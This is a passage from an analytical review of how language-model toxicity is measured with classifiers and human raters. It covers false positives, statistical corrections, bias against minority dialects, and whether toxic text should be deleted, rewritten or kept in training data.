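For each setting, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens, a quarter of them for toxic prompts. At least three raters from a pool of 49 contractors judged each continuation in the context of its prompt, without rating the prompt itself. A continuation that praises a people's folk songs is not toxic even if the prompt insults that people, while a harmless-looking phrase is toxic if it completes a demeaning sentence. The raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1 percent), counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

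A random sample from a detoxified model would contain hardly any high-scoring texts. The researchers therefore sorted the texts into four equal bands by the Perspective score of prompt and continuation together. They drew 35 percent of the sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15 percent from each of the two above. They then weighted the ratings to undo the over-sampling, which amounts to

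average human rating = Σ_b w_b h_b

where w_b is the share of the model's output that falls in band b, and h_b is the average rating of the texts sampled from that band.

This design measures the toxicity of high-scoring texts well but gives only a coarse overall average. The lowest band supplied 105 of the 300 texts. If that band contains 90 percent of a model's output, each of its texts represents almost 0.9 percent of the total, and one rater's vote out of three can move the overall average by about 0.3 percentage points. The study could therefore confirm a large drop in toxicity, but not a difference between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent toxic output.

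The raters often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any classifier can agree with human judgement. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 for the baseline's texts and 0.48 overall. They disagreed about sarcasm, news-style reports of violence, quotations of toxic text and rudeness towards hateful groups. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) used part of the raters' instructions to label continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and got an alpha of only 0.36, though it calculated disagreement slightly differently.

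To protect the raters, Welbl and colleagues limited texts with toxicity scores above 0.5 to 30 percent of the sample. Even so, 62 percent of the raters reported at some point that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

### Lower averages, but more false positives

As detoxification became stronger, the average human toxicity rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the settings ranked in largely the same order on both. So the filters did make the model less toxic, not just lower its classifier scores. The raters also found the texts about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, although the filtered models lost quality in other ways.

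For texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 in every setting, but the average human rating dropped as detoxification became stronger, and ended near zero. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. Welbl and colleagues' examples include a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90), an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95) and a review of music software with the word "idiot" in its name (0.81).

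The evidence for the strongest setting is weak because the model with both filters and PPLM produced only three texts scoring above 0.75, not the planned 45. Even if half of all such texts were toxic, three in a row would be harmless one time in eight. The decline across the weaker settings, which had more texts, is better evidence.

Perspective's scores matched human ratings less closely with some detoxification methods, but not with all of them. Across all the rated texts, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the baseline, 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and 0.17 with the output filter added. It was 0.49 again with PPLM added to both filters, and 0.59 with PPLM alone. Welbl and colleagues do not explain why.

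Many of the false positives mentioned an identity group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all the baseline's texts, but in 4.1 percent of those flagged with scores above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, the share of flagged texts containing "gay" rose to 30.2 percent, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts that mentioned such terms and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear.

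The filter probably did little to reduce the number of Perspective-flagged texts that contained the word "gay". If the risk is equal across prompts, the published toxicity probabilities imply that flagged texts became three to eight times rarer, depending on text length. The share of flagged texts containing "gay" rose about sevenfold, so their number would have stayed roughly the same or even doubled.

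Perspective's bias against African-American English may have had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets to prompt the model with the strictest training filter. Its toxicity probability was 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters' average ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, so they did not find the first group more toxic. But with only 100 texts in each group, the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, and the comparison could have missed a real difference.

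### Why false positives take over

False positives can come to dominate even if the classifier itself does not get any worse. Let p be the true share of toxic texts, s the classifier's sensitivity (the share of toxic texts that it flags) and r its false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that it flags). The flagged share f is then

f = p × s + (1 − p) × r

Detoxification lowers the first term. The second term stays almost the same, because nearly all texts were harmless to begin with. Here is what happens with an assumed sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent:

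| Truly toxic | Flagged | Share of flagged texts that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.48% | 11% |
| 2% | 2.09% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.90% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 86% |
| 0.05% | 0.54% | 93% |
| 0% | 0.50% | 100% |

A method that cuts true toxicity from 0.1 to 0.05 percent has removed half of the toxic texts, but the flagged share falls only from 0.58 to 0.54 percent. This is a measured improvement of 7 percent, which chance could easily hide. Even if a method removed every toxic text, the flagged share would not fall below the false positive rate.

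The floor starts to matter when p × s is about as large as r. In this example, half of the flagged texts are harmless when true toxicity is about 0.6 percent. By the equal-risk formula, GPT-2 and DeepMind's baseline both produced flagged text in more than 2 percent of continuations of non-toxic prompts, so false positives would have been a modest problem for them. Strong detoxification lowers a model's rate well below that level.

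The false positive rate in DeepMind's strongest setting was probably much lower than 0.5 percent. With 25 continuations per prompt, a rate of 0.5 percent would give even a model that never produced toxic text a toxicity probability of 12 percent, but Welbl and colleagues measured 1 percent. If the false positives were spread evenly over the prompts, their rate was no more than about 0.05 percent. The rate could have been higher if the false positives were concentrated on a few prompts, such as those that name an identity group. The output filter may also have discarded harmless texts that Perspective would have flagged.

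A sensitivity of 80 percent may be optimistic. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, compared Perspective with the majority vote of three of its researchers. Perspective caught 64 percent of the texts that the majority considered toxic, and 47 percent of the texts it flagged were false positives. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic texts that were flagged, also depends on how common toxic text was. If 1 percent of the texts had been toxic, the rate would have been about 0.6 percent.

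### Correcting the flagged share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that solves the equation above for p:

p = (f − r) / (s − r)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for automatic judges of language models. With a flagged share of 0.58 percent and the assumed error rates, the correction returns the true value of 0.1 percent.

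But researchers have to estimate the error rates, and when the true value is near zero, a small error in r causes a large error in the result. Suppose the flagged share is still 0.58 percent. If researchers estimate r at 0.4 percent, the correction gives 0.23 percent, more than twice the true value. If they estimate it at 0.6 percent, the correction gives −0.03 percent, which is impossible. The formula subtracts r from the flagged share, and the two are so close that the error in r can be larger than the difference between them.

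Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. If researchers score n outputs, measure s on m toxic texts labelled by hand and measure r on h harmless ones, it is

Var(p) = [ f(1 − f)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)² r(1 − r)/h ] / (s − r)²

When p is close to zero, the middle term is close to zero too. The first term shrinks as the model writes more text, which is easy. The last term shrinks only if people label more harmless texts. In the example, 1,000 such labels would leave a standard error of 0.28 percentage points on an estimate of 0.10 percent. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 31,000 labels.

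Edwards and colleagues illustrate the problem using data from a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women in a survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 percent. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

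The correction is more useful when toxicity is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates a low rate and underestimates a high one. For a judge with 80 percent sensitivity and a 0.5 percent false positive rate, the switch occurs at a true rate of 2.4 percent. If a method lowered true toxicity from 10 to 0.1 percent, the share of texts flagged by this judge would fall from 8.45 to 0.58 percent, and a 100-fold improvement would look like a 15-fold one. The paper also recommends a small pilot to decide how to divide human labels between toxic and harmless texts. For a very clean model, nearly all the labels should go to harmless texts.

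The classifier may also have different false positive rates for a detoxified model and its baseline, which makes the two harder to compare. Suppose both models write 0.1 percent toxic text, but the classifier flags 0.5 percent of the baseline's harmless texts and only 0.2 percent of the detoxified model's. The flagged share falls from 0.58 to 0.28 percent although the method has removed no toxicity. If the researchers correct both results using the baseline's error rates, they get an estimated toxic share of −0.28 percent for the detoxified model.

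Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same error rates for both models can even reverse a comparison. Two language models answered exam questions, and a third model judged their answers. In one subject, the judge was much better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. With shared error rates, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking s − r for each model, since the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. The difference is large in the toxicity example, at 0.795, but the correction still fails because even a slight error in r is large compared with p.

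A better use of human labels is to have people read the flagged texts. Multiplying the flagged share by the fraction that raters confirm as toxic gives p × s without requiring the false positive rate. In the example, reading 1,000 flagged texts would give 0.080 percent with a standard error of about 0.006 points, compared with 0.28 for the correction using the same number of labels. This method still leaves out toxic texts that the classifier misses, but if the classifier misses a similar proportion for both models, the ratio between them will be about right. DeepMind similarly over-sampled high-scoring texts, but also included some low-scoring ones.

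### Nvidia's raters and the worst of 25

A 2022 Nvidia study, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, found much closer agreement between Perspective and people. Wang, Ping and colleagues trained five models, with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, on the same text. The models' expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts ranged from 0.56 to 0.57, and their toxicity probability from 57 to 59 percent. Toxicity barely changed with model size, which suggests that it comes from the training data.

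The researchers' main detoxification method has the model write its own training text. They had it generate 100,000 documents, kept the half with the lowest Perspective scores and trained the model further on those. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the best version of this method lowered toxicity probability from 59 to 37 percent, while further training on clean web text lowered it to 43 percent. Training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic didn't help (61 percent), probably because those comments still had higher toxicity scores than the filtered text.

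For the human study, Wang and colleagues took 300 prompts and 19 models or combinations of methods. They had each model write 25 continuations per prompt and showed raters only the one with the highest Perspective score. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each text by much the same rules as in DeepMind's study. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Perspective, expected max. toxicity | Average human rating of the selected texts |
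|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters, baseline | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 530 billion parameters, baseline | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, baseline | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 1.3 billion, trained on clean web text | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion, trained on its own clean text | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 1.3 billion, DExperts | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1.3 billion, own clean text and DExperts | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Across all 19, the correlation between the two columns was 0.97. People also confirmed that the five baselines were about equally toxic, with ratings from 0.42 to 0.45, and that the largest model was harder to detoxify than the smallest.

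The high correlation depends partly on the large gaps between methods, and small gaps were less reliable. After one version of the training, a model with 8.3 billion parameters scored 0.44 for toxicity with Perspective and 0.33 with human raters. After another version, a model with 357 million parameters scored 0.42 and 0.37. The smaller model was slightly less toxic by Perspective's scores but more toxic by the raters'. With 300 texts per model, each human average has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so the 0.04 difference between the raters' scores could be due to chance.

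Wang and colleagues at Nvidia see their findings as confirming DeepMind's, and both studies did find that average human toxicity ratings fall when average Perspective scores fall a lot. DeepMind's other finding concerns individual high-scoring texts from very clean models, and Nvidia tested no models as clean as those. The cleanest of Nvidia's 19 models still had a toxicity probability of 14 percent, which means roughly 0.6 percent of single continuations were toxic if every prompt carried equal risk. The same calculation gives about 0.1 percent for DeepMind's strongest setting. Nvidia's models still produced enough real abuse to outweigh many of the classifier's mistakes.

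Showing raters only the worst of 25 texts also made differences easier to see. When Liu and colleagues' raters compared random texts, DExperts led GPT-2 by only 10 percentage points. Nvidia's raters saw texts that were likely to be toxic, and DExperts lowered the average rating from 0.44 to 0.28. But because Nvidia chose the texts by their Perspective scores, the raters would seldom have seen abuse that Perspective scored low. A method that replaced open insults with veiled ones could have received low toxicity scores from both Perspective and the raters.

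### Newer models and newer checks

Current models often score in the range where false positives matter most. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, on 2,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts and scored the output with Detoxify. The average score was about 0.003, and the highest-scoring tenth averaged only 0.02. A detoxification method has almost nothing to remove from such a model, and a lower average would not show whether any abusive text had disappeared.

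Many new methods still use a Perspective score threshold to count toxic outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for example, counts every output that scores above 0.5 as toxic. Human checks are usually small. For *CausalDetox* (2026), raters judged 60 outputs for toxicity and fluency without knowing which model had written them. If those outputs were split evenly between two models, each would have 30, and reclassifying one text would change a model's toxic share by more than 3 percentage points.

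One check of Perspective against human raters was more favourable. For *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three of the researchers labelled texts written by models that also take images as input. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.88, and it stayed the same when they added Perspective as a fourth rater with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5. On a second set of texts, adding Perspective lowered kappa from 0.86 to 0.72. The first set covered a broad range of toxicity scores, so it probably contained many clear cases, which would make agreement easier than among the few high-scoring texts of a very clean model.

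Wording can also affect the scores. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, had GPT-4o rewrite prompts from RealToxicityPrompts as if they came from finance, sport, chemical engineering or social media. Perspective then flagged fewer of five models' outputs as toxic. Gugg and colleagues conclude that specialised vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier. But the rewritten prompts may also have led the models to write less toxic text, and the experiment had no human ratings of the outputs to separate the two explanations.

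When a model produces very little toxic text, it may be practical to read all the texts with the highest scores. Zhou also tested Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 prompts. Only about 42 of its continuations had a Detoxify score above 0.9, few enough for several people to read in an afternoon.

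## What detoxification costs, and the case for keeping toxic training data

Two detoxification methods can produce nearly the same toxicity score and still differ greatly in their other effects on the model. Some make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline is often largest for text by or about groups whose language is already misjudged by toxicity classifiers. These side effects have led some researchers to question whether developers should remove toxic text from the training data at all.

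### Worse predictions for African-American English

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four methods on the medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. All four used Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled, as training data. The test texts were tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

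This experiment measured the detoxified model's perplexity on tweets, which reflects how well the model could still predict people's language, not how fluent its own output was. With PPLM, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its former value on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and to 4.3 times on tweets that mentioned an identity. The probability of a typical token therefore fell to about 48 percent of its former value in the first group and 23 percent in the second. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English.

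Unmodified GPT-2 had about three times as much perplexity on African-American tweets as on White-aligned ones, and the ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, ω. ω is an exponent, so if GeDi's non-toxic probability is typically half as high for African-American English, each unit increase in ω roughly doubles the ratio, ignoring the rescaling. Perplexity rises sharply when a model has made a few words nearly impossible, even if it can write readable text without them, so a ratio of 400 doesn't mean that the model writes 400 times worse. At GeDi's usual setting, ω = 30, the perplexities were close to infinite.

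Human ratings are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's for 100 prompts, which were the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English. They rated the continuations from every method less toxic than GPT-2's, but also less fluent for every method except further training. More than 80 percent found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt's topic. Quality was even lower on African-American prompts, where every method tended to change the subject, and raters preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often as on White-aligned prompts. With 50 prompts per dialect, a preference share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the study cannot rank methods with similar results. The drop in quality on African-American English is more convincing because all four methods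 showed it.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mislabel it as toxic, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a method trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities along with the abuse. The methods were also trained on news-site comments but tested on tweets, and this mismatch may have hurt the less common dialect more. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would separate the two causes.

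### What DeepMind's training filter cost

Welbl and colleagues measured how much a model's performance drops when its whole training corpus is filtered. They report the loss, which is the average of −ln P(token), or the logarithm of perplexity. They also used LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use the wider context to predict the last word of a passage from a novel.

| Model | Loss, text with toxicity below 0.1 | Loss, text with toxicity of 0.5 or more | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
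|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Filter at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Filter at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Filter at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

The most heavily filtered model had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Compared with that smaller model, it was slightly better on clean text, far worse on toxic text, and 7 points worse on LAMBADA, which tests understanding of passages from novels. The higher loss on toxic text is partly intended, but the worse LAMBADA score is an unwanted side effect.

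The last tightening of the filter, from a threshold of 0.1 to 0.05, lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.20 to 0.17 and reduced LAMBADA accuracy by 9 points. A developer who considered both measures would probably not choose the stricter filter, although it does better on toxicity alone.

The strictest filter left 22 percent of the documents, so the model may have performed worse just because it had less text. Welbl and colleagues describe no control model trained on a random 22 percent. But they saw no sign of overfitting, and the training run was short enough that a shortage of text is unlikely. The run used 300,000 batches of 256 sequences, or 77 million sequences, and the filtered corpus had 78 million documents. If a sequence held about one document, the model read the filtered corpus only about once. It more likely performed worse because the remaining text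 was less varied.

The filter also affected groups unequally. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase afterward. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African-American tweets than on White-aligned ones (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

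Other filters remove mentions of different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mention named people. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13 percent and 0.11 percent. Pornography accounts for part of the word list's effect, because the Western women whose mentions were removed by it and similar filters were most often pornographic actors. Outsiders can seldom repeat such checks on commercial models, because recent technical reports contain little detail about the filters used.

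For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to review sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text may be lower.

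### How a filter can be biased without raising the loss

A small rise in loss does not show that a method has treated groups fairly. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose a model gives a document x of n tokens the probability p(x). A filter accepts x with probability c(x) and otherwise has the model write a new document. The acceptance probability never falls below some small ε, so that the program cannot reject texts forever. The filtered system then produces x with probability

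q(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, q(x) is at least ε p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token + (−ln ε) / n

The filter changes the loss once per document, and averaging spreads that change over all the document's tokens. Suppose half of a model's texts about actors concern women, and the filter accepts every text about men but only 1 percent of those about women. The share about women then falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. For a 100-token text, however, the loss rises by only 0.039 per token if the text is about a woman and falls by 0.007 if it is about a man, so a researcher who compared the losses would see almost no harm. DeepMind's strictest training filter, by comparison, added 0.17 per token on clean text.

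Welbl and colleagues calculated that, in their own tests, choosing the best of four outputs raised the loss for each of six groups by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. The proof shows that a badly biased classifier could produce similar figures. Small, even increases are therefore not evidence of fairness, although a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias. The same caution applies to Xu and colleagues, who left the output filter out of their perplexity results because it acts only after the model has generated its text. Finding this kind of bias requires reading the output and counting how often each group appears.

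### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering toxic text out of the training data also makes a model worse at recognising such text, which is a reason to keep it in. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering either of two large corpora for toxicity weakened a model's ability both to write toxic text and to identify it. DeepMind also found that a toxicity classifier built on its filtered model's internal activations had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false positives) of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

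*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model which recognises toxicity well is easier to detoxify. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in their activation space. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, so pushing the activations away from one concept disturbs others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts.

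They first tried this on a tiny network that had to represent twelve features, each a simple repeating sequence, in four-dimensional activations. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same line. As a rare feature became more common in the training data, its entanglement fell towards the average of the other features.

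For the main experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. No version lost clean data this way, but those with more 4chan also had more text in total.

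To look for a clearer representation of toxicity, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to distinguish toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen. They trained one probe on each attention head, a part of the network that gathers information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the one trained without it, and more of them reached high accuracy.

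The detoxification came after training. Inference-time intervention, or steering, shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity as the model generates text. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They used Perspective to score continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

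| Training data | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
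| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic in every case when both received the same treatment.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the best share was 10 percent on RealToxicityPrompts and 15 percent on ToxiGen, and both results worsened at 20 percent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

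### How well the argument holds up

Comparing the models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because strong steering raises its loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. Loss is about equal with medium steering on the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering on the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The probes were trained on ToxiGen, and the steering probably used the same directions, which would explain why the gain was largest there.

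DPO provides better evidence. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 29.67 to 13.02 when 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, at almost the same loss. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning on instructions, it fell only from 28.00 to 25.78. The value of toxic training data therefore depends heavily on the training method the developer uses afterward.

The explanation is less secure than the results. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network, where lack of space forces directions to overlap. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

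√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) ]

The minimum overlap is 0.43 for twelve features in four dimensions. When N is very large, it approaches 1/√M, or about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that the paper gives for Olmo-1B. Larger models usually have even more dimensions. Overlap in the toy network was about 0.8, well above the minimum, so scarce data could still make a concept overlap with others in a model that has enough dimensions to keep them nearly separate. But the toy result is little guide to how much they would overlap.

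In Olmo, more accurate probes show that toxicity became easier to detect, but not that it became more separate from other concepts. Steering did more damage to the 4chan model, which suggests toxicity was less separate there, unless the same nominal strength moved that model's activations further. Detection also kept improving as the share of 4chan data rose to 25 percent, while steering worked best at 10 percent, so a clearer concept of toxicity cannot be the only factor in how well steering works.

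The experiment used a single model size, a short training run and two random seeds per mixture. All the added toxicity came from 4chan, a forum with its own slang and format. A model could learn "text from 4chan" as a distinct category that is easy to suppress, whereas abuse scattered through ordinary web pages might be harder to separate. Developers deciding whether to filter their data face this scattered abuse, which usually makes up well below 10 percent of the corpus. A run with the same share of toxic text from many sources would test whether scattered abuse is harder to separate.

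Perspective did all the scoring, and the study reports no human ratings of the outputs. A few false positives can't explain the gap between 29.67 and 13.02, but steering could have moved the model from open insults to veiled ones that Perspective misses. The researchers also didn't measure perplexity on minority dialects, so it's unknown whether adding 4chan data would avoid the losses that Xu and colleagues found.

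They also tested attacks that search for text strings that make a model produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean one. This 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

Developers can keep toxic text in the training data by letting the model read it without training the model to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, continued training Olmo-1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from toxic Reddit documents. They removed the training reward for predicting tokens in toxic sentences but left those sentences in the context, so the model had to understand them to predict the harmless text that followed. The resulting model recognised toxic comments better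 than one trained normally on the same documents, and wrote less toxic text. Including only the harmless Reddit sentences brought no such improvement in recognition, which supports the idea that models need to see some abuse. But this experiment, too, used a billion-parameter model and one source of toxic text.

### Rewriting toxic text

*Detoxification for LLM* proposes instructing a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite each toxic text without changing its meaning. A smaller model trained on hate speech runs alongside it to identify words to avoid, much like the anti-expert in DExperts.

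At each step, the program measures how far the two models' predictions differ. If δ is that difference, the strength of the correction is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

which is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. The program selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly relative to the rewriting model, and lowers each one's logit by α times the size of the toxic model's logit. A larger α also means that it selects more tokens. It then produces several versions at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity, according to Detoxify, and similarity to the original.

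The researchers rewrote a hate-speech dataset, trained four existing models further on the result, and drew 25 continuations for each ToxiGen prompt. The competing methods were DExperts, UniDetox and LM-Steer, which steers a model through its word vectors. These are the results for two of the models, on the kinds of prejudice that the rewritten data covered. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to length:

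| Method | GPT-2 XL, toxicity probability | GPT-2 XL, perplexity | GPT-2 XL, variety | LLaMA2-7B, toxicity probability | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.54 | 17.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 7.46 |
| LM-Steer | 0.42 | 19.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 11.62 |
| DExperts | 0.48 | 18.12 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 10.57 |
| UniDetox | 0.42 | 11.30 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 7.04 |
| Rewritten text | 0.18 | 21.45 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 18.42 |

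The paper's headline fall in toxicity probability, from 0.42 to 0.18, is the difference between the best competing methods and rewriting. Unmodified GPT-2 XL scored 0.54. Rewriting achieved the lowest toxicity on all four models for these kinds of prejudice. For prejudice against disabled people, which the rewritten data did not cover, UniDetox did about as well on OPT-6.7B (0.18 against 0.19), with half the perplexity (10.94 against 22.87). A developer choosing between the two in that case would have good reason to prefer UniDetox.

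The variety of continuations fell by half on GPT-2 XL, which may exaggerate the improvement in toxicity probability, because 25 similar continuations give a model fewer independent chances to produce a toxic one. If they were equivalent to only 12 independent continuations, and every prompt carried equal risk, a toxicity probability of 0.54 would fall to 0.31 without the average continuation becoming any less toxic. The toxic fraction would not be affected in this way.

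The researchers used Detoxify both to select the rewritten texts and to score the final models, and they did no systematic human evaluation. This matters particularly for a method that tries to preserve meaning, since a hateful claim in polite words could score well on both toxicity and similarity. The experiment also doesn't test the central promise, because the researchers trained finished models on a rewritten collection of hate speech instead of rewriting a pretraining corpus. They also didn't compare this with deleting the toxic texts and training on ordinary ones instead.

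### What would decide between deleting, rewriting and keeping

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made the closest direct comparison in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus and gave each the same safety training. They then trained the models further on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and measured how many harmful requests the models still answered.

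| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with texts explaining why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting did worst, keeping did better, and rewriting did better still, but adding new examples of good behaviour produced the largest gains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied a different problem, similarly reports that adding documents about AI systems behaving well helped more than filtering out discussion of AI misbehaviour. The poor result for deletion comes from a very strict filter, which removed everything the safety classifier had not given its safest rating. Answering a harmful request is also different from writing abuse, so these figures cannot settle the question for toxicity.

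Results from filtering out dangerous knowledge do not carry over to toxicity either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it later, and contrasted this with the weaker results for toxicity. A likely reason is that a model needs specialised facts to explain a biological weapon but can compose an insult from everyday words.

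A decisive experiment would train models from scratch on the same number of tokens, with the toxic passages kept, deleted or rewritten, and ordinary text replacing any that were deleted. The passages would come from many sources, at the rate found on the web, and the experiment would cover several model sizes. Each model would then get the same detoxification, at several strengths, so that researchers could compare toxicity at equal loss. They would need human raters and a classifier not used in the filtering or rewriting. They would also need to test the models on minority dialects and count how often different groups appear in the output.

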